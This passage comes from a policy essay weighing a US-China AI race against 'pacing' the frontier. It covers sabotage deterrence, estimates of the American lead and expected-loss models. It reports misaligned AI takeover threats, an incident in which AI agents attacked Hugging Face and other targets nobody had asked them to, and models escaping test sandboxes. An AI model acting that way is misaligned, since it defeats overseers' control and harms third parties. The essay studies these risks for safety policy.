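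This reasoning shows that a decisive advantage and a loss of control are both more likely in the same circumstances, but not how likely a loss of control is. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on that probability, yet they conclude that it is "high". Their argument supports only the weaker claim that it is higher than it would be if AI developed slowly. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept every step of the reasoning and still support racing China.

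The dangers of war and of losing control also trade off to some extent. If the leap takes weeks, China may not notice in time to attack, but developers have little hope of keeping up. If it takes several years, developers have more time to learn, but China also has more time to catch up or intervene. Delaney thinks a leap lasting months to years would give China time to respond and might still give the United States a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on a leap of that length. The probabilities of war and of losing control therefore shouldn't simply be added as if both were at their highest together, but changing the speed of the leap reduces one danger mainly by increasing the other.

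In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI system gives a country a decisive advantage only while the country controls it. Even a government that cares only about national power must therefore subtract any chance of losing control from its chance of winning.

### What a lead can buy

Advocates who accept all this can still argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead is the best protection against accidents because the leader has time to stop and do safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the most capable AI it knows how to build and use safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built. Development is safe while the safety range is ahead of the frontier. Researchers can test systems to see whether the frontier is about to overtake the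 safety range, but the tests help only if the developer can stop after a bad result.

Much of today's safety research consists of such tests. For example, researchers look for dangerous abilities or check whether a model has goals its makers did not intend. A developer that refuses to slow down gets much less from this work, however good it is. Methods for supervising AI systems have the same weakness, because somebody has to act when they reveal a problem.

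Having less time to study each generation of AI also has a cumulative effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that, in a race, researchers will have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Automated safety research might offset part of the loss, but competitors would be under pressure to use their AI systems to increase capability instead.

None of this rules out racing first and pausing later, as Aschenbrenner proposes. During a real pause, the safety range could catch up. But Rendall and colleagues question the other steps in the plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack by China. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it without losses Americans would find unbearable. The government in charge would also have to want those rules, and they doubt that the Trump administration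 does. An advocate could reply that governments change, but if the plan works only under a careful government, it gives little reason to start racing under one that isn't.

A pause for alignment research would also leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AI could take power.
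- People who control an obedient AI could use it to dominate everybody else.
- A state could start a preventive war.
- A series of rapid disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapsed.
- People could hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, under competitive pressure, until they no longer controlled their own societies.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so refuting one does little to refute the rest. As an illustration, if each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. Better alignment directly addresses only the danger of takeover by a misaligned AI, and it may make domination by people easier, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator. Reducing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could help with some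 of this work, but faster computers cannot shorten the time that elections, legislation and negotiations take.

The longer list of dangers counts against the idea that the first country to build an AI it can control has finished the race and can relax. But the length of the list is not evidence that any of the dangers is likely, and some would exist without a race. Ordinary competition between companies, for instance, could lead to gradual dependence on AI.

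### Power over one's own country

Katzke and Futerman see a danger even if China does not attack and the American system does what its operators want. Those operators might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national-security establishment. A system that could defeat China would give this small group a similar advantage over the rest of the United States, including Congress, the courts and the regular armed forces, which would make a coup much easier.

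One safeguard would be an AI that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Its designers would have to decide which legal or moral principles override the instructions of the people in charge, and who may change those principles later. Lawyers, legislators and political philosophers should help answer those questions, but a race leaves little time for that, and the secrecy it requires keeps the public from taking part. Katzke and Futerman suspect that democracy might not be able to contain such a source of power, in which case the best Americans could hope for would be a benevolent despot.

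Their evidence doesn't fully support that last suspicion. Several developers with similar systems could check one another, and Congress could require several officials to approve any important use. But a single national project, as the US-China Commission's phrase "Manhattan Project-like" suggests, would remove the first check, and a government in a hurry would be tempted to skip the second.

How much this risk matters depends on why somebody wants to race. A person who cares only about keeping the United States safe from foreign domination could accept it. But Andreessen, Altman and Amodei have all presented the contest as one between democracy and authoritarian rule. An advocate of racing can still argue that American democracy might survive an American victory but almost certainly would not survive a Chinese one. That comparison is fair if those are the only two outcomes, but it gives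 no reason to prefer a race to an arrangement in which neither country wins.

### If the other country races anyway

The usual answer to all these warnings is that American restraint would leave the technology to China. Critics made the same argument against a ban on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone can be certain China will race whatever the United States does, because American behaviour influences Chinese behaviour. By racing, the United States signals to China that it considers AI decisive and can't be trusted to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* likewise treats the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless.

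Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and if China is not yet racing, an American attempt to beat it could prompt it to start. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is much less useful to a president who has strong evidence that China is already in one.

Their more practical suggestion, which does not depend on what China is doing, is for rival governments to share what they learn about alignment. Each has a reason to do so, since none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing safety research could help in the same way without a treaty. It would not be enough by itself, though, because a single reckless developer could ignore the research,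 and some methods that make AI more reliable also make it more useful to a competitor.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country can also try to stop a determined rival by threatening to sabotage its AI systems. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang had told Trump that January that America must win the AI war. The paper recommends that the United States keep up with China in AI and keep advanced chips away from dangerous users, but it rejects trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.

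*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the danger that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. It expects states to sabotage any project that seems close to success, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The paper treats this as the default situation and aims to make it predictable enough to prevent a war.

A state might sabotage an AI project in steps, first spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja say the main trigger for a response should be fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems build the next generation without people. They want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond and to keep discussing where the limits are. They also want governments to avoid sudden moves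 to put their data centres beyond reach, and eventually to let each other inspect them.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished building superintelligence, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

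#### Can the threat work?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to bury, on companies with lax security and on fragile supply chains. They may be right about the present, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that developers could use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and MAIM would become much more dangerous.

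A state also has to know when to act, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold in AI development that would justify starting a war. He fears that poor intelligence would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be before the United States used nuclear weapons, but no one has tested that limit.

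The comparison is only partly convincing. Automated research inside a company's computers is much harder to observe than a power grid failure, and people already share the work with AI to varying degrees. A rival might not know where the line was or whether anybody had crossed it. Delaney adds that a developer could increase automation in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

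The threat of a strike could even encourage a state to move faster. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then block the strike. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having an enemy destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threatened state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

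They also say that many critics' complaints are really about the race, because rivals will have poor information and reasons to attack whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. That is a fair defence of their prediction, but a weaker defence of their advice, because following the advice could change how likely an attack is. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and Americans to disperse, conceal and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or restricting AI progress.

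These disagreements depend on whether superintelligence would arrive in a sudden leap. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, protection and mutual promises make sense, and sabotage would risk a war over very little. If a leap is coming, a government that promised not to attack would have to wait while its rival became unbeatable. People who share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence therefore have more reason than Mazarr does to expect sabotage.

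Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence would work as proposed.

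His figures also imply about a 42 per cent chance of sabotage that causes such a delay, and about a 17 per cent chance that the United States does not back down afterwards. That last outcome would not always mean war, since the sabotage might consist only of cyberattacks. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and the RAND study's low estimate of the probability of war suggests that others would choose smaller numbers. But an advocate of racing who accepted anything close to his figures would have to treat a serious confrontation with China as a normal consequence of the policy.

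Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI, and sabotaging large data centres would not stop that progress. Eventually a developer could build dangerous systems in facilities too small or scattered for a rival to find. States would have to improve their safety methods and agree on verifiable rules while deterrence still worked.

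## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead

According to the race argument, the United States must move fast or lose to China, and many critics reply that moving fast brings its own disasters. Others accept both dangers but think the United States doesn't have to choose between them. If American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, they can use part of their lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted to do this late, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies wanted to start immediately.

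Supporters of slowing down while keeping a lead called this pacing. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth says a pause is like stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing is like not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. The word became popular through an open letter of July 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

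### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show the failures that researchers need to understand. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

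This reasoning alone doesn't establish when to slow down, since researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's. It works only during a period when models are advanced enough to learn from but still too weak to do irreversible harm. Amodei thinks that period has arrived and may be short.

One is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, provided some outside evidence for this in November, when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

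The other is an accident. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, though they did little damage. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he does not treat this one as OpenAI's failure alone.

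Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, calls this forecast the essay's testable claim, with a deadline in 2027. The forecast is only partly testable because Amodei predicts what AI agents will be able to do, and a year without a disaster could mean either that he was wrong or that developers improved their safeguards in time.

Neither development changed Amodei's view of China. In January he already feared a Chinese lead and accepted that AI might escape control. By September he thought the risk of accidents was closer and that researchers could now do something useful about it.

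### Three steps, and a limit on them

The first of Amodei's three steps is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's staff in a similar way. Parekh reports that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from limited redactions, and could say publicly when a redaction mattered. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

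In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to mediate and grant a waiver. He prefers checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model able to break out of the isolated environments developers commonly use for testing would need certified alignment before release. He thinks companies could more easily get around limits on ingredients such as computing power.

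The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and Amodei ranks the options by difficulty. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, but thinks testing through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. In Parekh's summary, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the nuclear arms limitation treaties of the 1970s, is "just on the edge of possible". Amodei considers a full pause unlikely any time soon.

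Without a global agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so Amodei wants the largest lead possible. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling. He would also act against the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

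Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "racing" to mean both slowing the competitor and freeing American developers from limits. Amodei argues for only the first. Nothing in the race argument shows that a government must do both. A government that fears China can withhold chips from it without also letting American companies move as fast as they can.

Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly backed the essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so "more cautiously". Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared, and the White House pushed back.

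These executives' public support is a weak signal, because it required nothing of them, and companies behind the leader gain if the leader slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's plan, though, gives governments much of the work.

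### A waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a sequel with more detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, sets out in five parts:

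- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed certain capability thresholds could not proceed without matching gains in safety and security.

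Recursive self-improvement accelerates when each new model is immediately used to develop its successor. The newest part of the proposal is a wait before that step, which Amodei suggests could last perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment that may be extended. During that time, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed the start of training for its next models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens already moved. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

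Competition among American companies explains the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when those companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone will lose its place to an American rival long before the United States loses its place to China, so no single company can safely use the country's lead to slow down unless a rule binds its competitors too. Anthropic's short wait is therefore weak evidence of how much delay the country's lead allows.

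### How far ahead the United States is

Several of the following estimates come from Tuquero (2026), *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, a PolitiFact fact-check from January. Amodei's estimate comes from his November essay.

| Who made the estimate | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | June 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, a research institute | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023 |
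| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2026 | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

These people measured different things. Sheehan, for instance, estimated how long a Chinese company takes to match the best new American model after its release. Still, most of the figures fall between six months and a year, and they come from people who disagree about policy. Huang, who wants to sell chips in China, said the country was "nanoseconds" behind, but his remark is better read as rhetoric than as an estimate.

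Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. He describes this as a lead of several years and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in research.

According to Parrack, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that it works only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If the American lab slowed to the Chinese lab's pace, he argues, it would need less than a third of its computing power for research and could put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. He also considers a case in which China puts half of all its computing power into research and the United States matches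 that amount. The United States would then have about 17 times as much computing power left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

The estimates of the lead don't fit the 1.9 figure very well. If an American lab had been working almost twice as fast as a Chinese one, its lead should have grown by most of a year every year, and nothing in the table suggests growth on that scale. Either the figure is too high or Chinese developers make up much of the difference by copying. Parrack could answer that computing power matters more as AI takes over research, so the advantage would appear mostly in the future. That is plausible, but then the nine-to-one ratio is a reason to expect a larger lead later, which a government could not use to slow down today.

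### What safety costs in time

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the writer Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report what they find.

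Two nonprofits that do such testing had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do its own. He expected the next major training run to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, which makes testing about a thousandth of the total. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next. If costs were 2 per cent higher, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

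Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of lead. On that scale, 2 per cent amounts to less than a week. His estimate is a good answer to the claim that reporting requirements will lose the race, but it doesn't show that pacing would take little from the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay takes several times as much from it as all the rules he considered, and a 60-to-90-day wait takes even more.

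A six-week wait is between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half. But a company still makes progress while it waits, because its staff keep working and can use the previous model. If AI help roughly doubles the speed of progress, as METR found at Anthropic, then working without any AI help for 60 to 90 days would lose only 30 to 45 days of progress, and working with an older model would lose less.

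However, the waits add up over successive generations of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, supposes for the sake of argument that a self-improvement loop takes six more generations. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, which he finds hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Even if each wait delayed progress by only half its length, the total delay would be 6 to 9 months, about the size of the whole American lead. The United States seems able to keep its lead through the proposed wait for one generation, but much less so through an entire intelligence explosion, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

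Pacing could also save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A steadier developer might avoid some of these setbacks. One company's bad year is weak evidence that slower development would take no longer overall, but it does show that a developer that chooses not to slow down may be delayed anyway.

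### Whether any delay is a gift to China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race in two ways, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. It can reach superintelligence first, or it can produce the open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants inspectors, tests and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

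Leavy is right that the plan fits badly with open-weight models at the frontier. But Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Americans could still publish weaker models. Qwen's popularity may also give China commercial and political influence in developing countries, but that falls short of the power to dominate every rival. Anyone racing for a decisive advantage should be reluctant to give away the most capable American models, since China could download them too.

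Leavy's objection on superintelligence would be decisive if Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed whatever American developers did, but there is reason to doubt that they would. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). AI Futures Project argues that if American companies build less capable models for a while, Chinese companies will have less to distil or steal, so China will slow down too. *America First*, a newsletter essay of August 2026, also suggests that coordination among American labs could slow frontier development and preserve their lead, though it calls this speculation.

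How much a US delay would also slow China depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying US models, which nobody outside the Chinese labs knows. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate. The effect also depends on whether a company delays release or research. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a company that uses a finished model internally but withholds it from the public gives copiers less to work with and doesn't slow its own research. Delaying the research itself slows the company's progress and uses up some of the lead. Anthropic has delayed both releases and research.

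The United States could also lose its lead if China stole model weights. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that leading labs are not on track to protect themselves from a hostile state, and he calls a lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. If so, spending six weeks on security could preserve more of the lead than it uses up. Aschenbrenner also wants labs locked down, so advocates of racing have their own reason to accept a delay for security.

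Chip sales probably matter more than any of these delays. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips freely. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful AI chip, with restrictions. By Parrack's estimate, the ratio was still about nine to one in October. An official who called a 90-day wait reckless but supported unrestricted chip sales would be worrying about the smaller loss.

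### Whether anyone can measure the lead

To slow down and still keep a lead, a country needs some idea of how large the lead is. Bauschard (2026), a writer on AI and education with a background in debating, doubts in *The Race to What?* that "lead" has a clear meaning. A country might be ahead in solving mathematics problems but behind in robots, factories or the number of people who use AI, and the best model might be American in September and Chinese in October. He would count only a gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim's systems cannot detect or recover from.

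Even estimates of the US lead in model quality alone range from three to eighteen months. Companies also keep some models to themselves. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in 2026, so a comparison of public models would have missed part of what it had. Chinese developers could hold back models too. If the lead is three months, a 90-day wait could use up all of it.

This is a serious objection to a fixed delay, but a weaker one to a short delay that regulators can lengthen or shorten. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its preferred limit as evidence comes in, tightening it if China regulates too and relaxing it if China accelerates. Computing power is also easier to estimate than a model's ability, although smuggling and secret facilities make those estimates uncertain.

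Uncertainty about the size of the US lead is also a problem for the case for racing. Aschenbrenner would slow down only with a comfortable lead, so he too needs to know how large it is, and at a much more dangerous time. An advocate of racing who says the lead is too uncertain to justify slowing down now has to explain how leaders could use it to slow down during an intelligence explosion.

### The premise that pacing keeps

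Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues that projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if those projects went well, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard finds this "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and organised military units. In his essay, Amodei doesn't explain how a better model makes up for a lack of those, or say how long a Chinese lead would have to last to be dangerous.

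Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while imagining the same systems in China as obedient weapons of the state. Amodei presents these as alternative outcomes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Chinese AI could escape control, or it could work and make China dominant. But the more likely it is to escape control, the less likely a Chinese lead is to bring a Chinese victory, and the more each country gains if the other slows down.

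Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He disputes how dangerous a small Chinese lead would be, which determines how far America can slow down. If a brief Chinese lead would be tolerable, Amodei's limit is too strict and the United States could wait longer than its lead allows. Amodei discusses the possible harms of Chinese AI, including the risk of permanent dictatorship, at greater length elsewhere. But his limit also assumes that falling even slightly behind would be enough to cause them.

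The limit also exposes pacing to the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, since the large lead Amodei wants could itself alarm Beijing. Slower progress at the frontier could ease that fear, but his plan also includes tighter export controls, which could increase it.

### When the lead is too short

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, which he says would greatly reduce the risk. He also says that the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China and should slow down by no more than its lead. With their current lead, democracies that slowed down alone would therefore gain only part of the time he wants. Anthropic has estimated that tighter controls on chips and copying could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. China might also slow down, either because it has less to copy or because it agrees to.

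In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei's answer on China. He writes that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the export-control bills that Amodei backs. But he thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up a dangerous race by trying to lead it. If he is right, the precautions that the United States can take while keeping its lead may not be enough.

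AI Futures Project proposes stronger measures than Amodei does. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Like Amodei's waiting period, this rule would slow development little if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose it. It would slow development most if AI contributes a great deal, when researchers would have the least time to understand each new system, though that is also when falling behind China would matter most.

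The group offers an example of what slowing down might achieve, though it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In the example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work would take a year and a half, with a 75 per cent chance of AI permanently seizing power. Careful regulation might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Many people would choose much lower numbers, and if the chance at full speed were 2 per cent, a few months of safety work might be enough.

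If the group's numbers are roughly right, the United States could use its whole lead for safety work and still face a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing control. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but also that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. A government that had used up its lead and still considered its systems unsafe could follow both principles only by reaching an agreement with China. Otherwise, it would have to decide whether it feared its own AI more than a Chinese victory.

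## When ranking a Chinese victory as the worse danger justifies racing

An official can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe, fear a Chinese victory more, and still have no good reason to race. Racing makes a Chinese victory less likely, but it also makes an accident more likely, because developers have less time for safety work. The official therefore has to compare two changes, each multiplied by the harm at stake. Leaving war aside for the moment, racing pays only if:

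(fall in the chance of a Chinese victory × loss from a Chinese victory) > (rise in the chance of an accident × loss from an accident)

This comparison does not include the total size of each danger, because even an enormous danger can be a poor reason to adopt a policy that barely reduces it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would lose 60 units of whatever it values if China won the race, and 100 if there were an accident.

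| | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Chinese victory | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of an accident | 5% | 15% |
| Expected loss from a Chinese victory | 18 | 9 |
| Expected loss from an accident | 5 | 15 |
| Total expected loss | 23 | 24 |

Under restraint, adversary risk is more than three times as large as accident risk, so an official would be right to rank it first. Racing is still slightly worse than restraint, because it removes 9 units of expected loss and adds 10. It would be better only if the chance of an accident stayed below 14 per cent.

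The margin in this example is thin, and racing would be the better choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese victory to 13 per cent instead of 15. The example shows only that ranking a Chinese victory as the worse danger doesn't settle whether the United States should race.

Some people instead use the ranking to mean that a Chinese victory, if it happened, would be worse than an accident. They might prefer a disaster that killed millions of people to permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship. Suppose a Chinese victory counts as 100 units of harm and an accident as 60. With the same chances, racing is clearly better, since it prevents 15 units of harm and adds 6. But if racing lowered the chance of a Chinese victory only from 30 to 25 per cent, it would prevent 5 units and still add 6, so even these people should prefer restraint.

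### War, and accidents in China

Racing could also change the chance of a war. If a war would bring a loss of 80, and racing raises its chance from 1 per cent to 3, the expected loss is 23.8 under restraint and 26.4 under racing. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of an accident stays below 12.4 per cent. A small change in the chance of war matters because the loss is so large. Racing might instead make war less likely, since Prasad and Welch fear that an American pause could tempt Xi Jinping to attack Taiwan.

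Advocates of racing can reasonably object that the original example treats every Chinese success as a Chinese victory. A Chinese developer could also lose control of its system, and the resulting catastrophe would extend beyond China.

In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which will end in either Chinese domination or loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad. It therefore prefers a 10 per cent chance of ruin to a 20 per cent one, and builds the system despite the danger to humanity.

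Katzke and Futerman reject racing overall, but this fairly explains why a frightened government might choose it. The example assumes, though, that the American project removes the Chinese danger completely. If it only halved that danger, to 10 per cent, the two options would be about equally bad.

The worked example needs a similar correction. Suppose that China is as likely as before to reach decisive AI power first, but that some Chinese successes end in a loss of control, which is scored as a loss of 100 instead of 60. If more than a sixth of them end that way, racing has the lower expected loss. But this assumes that Chinese developers are equally careful whether or not America races, and they would probably hurry too if it did. If they lost control a fifth of the time under American restraint and two-fifths of the time in a race, restraint would again have the lower expected loss, at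 25.4 against 26.4.

### When China can choose too

China's government makes choices partly in response to what Washington does, but the analysis so far has treated its behaviour as a fixed set of odds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view they oppose. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

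| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country gets more by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 2 instead of 0 if the other races). So both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two payoffs. They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophes it could cause, but this doesn't change either country's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a country racing alone would dominate the other. Racing alone is now no better than joint restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

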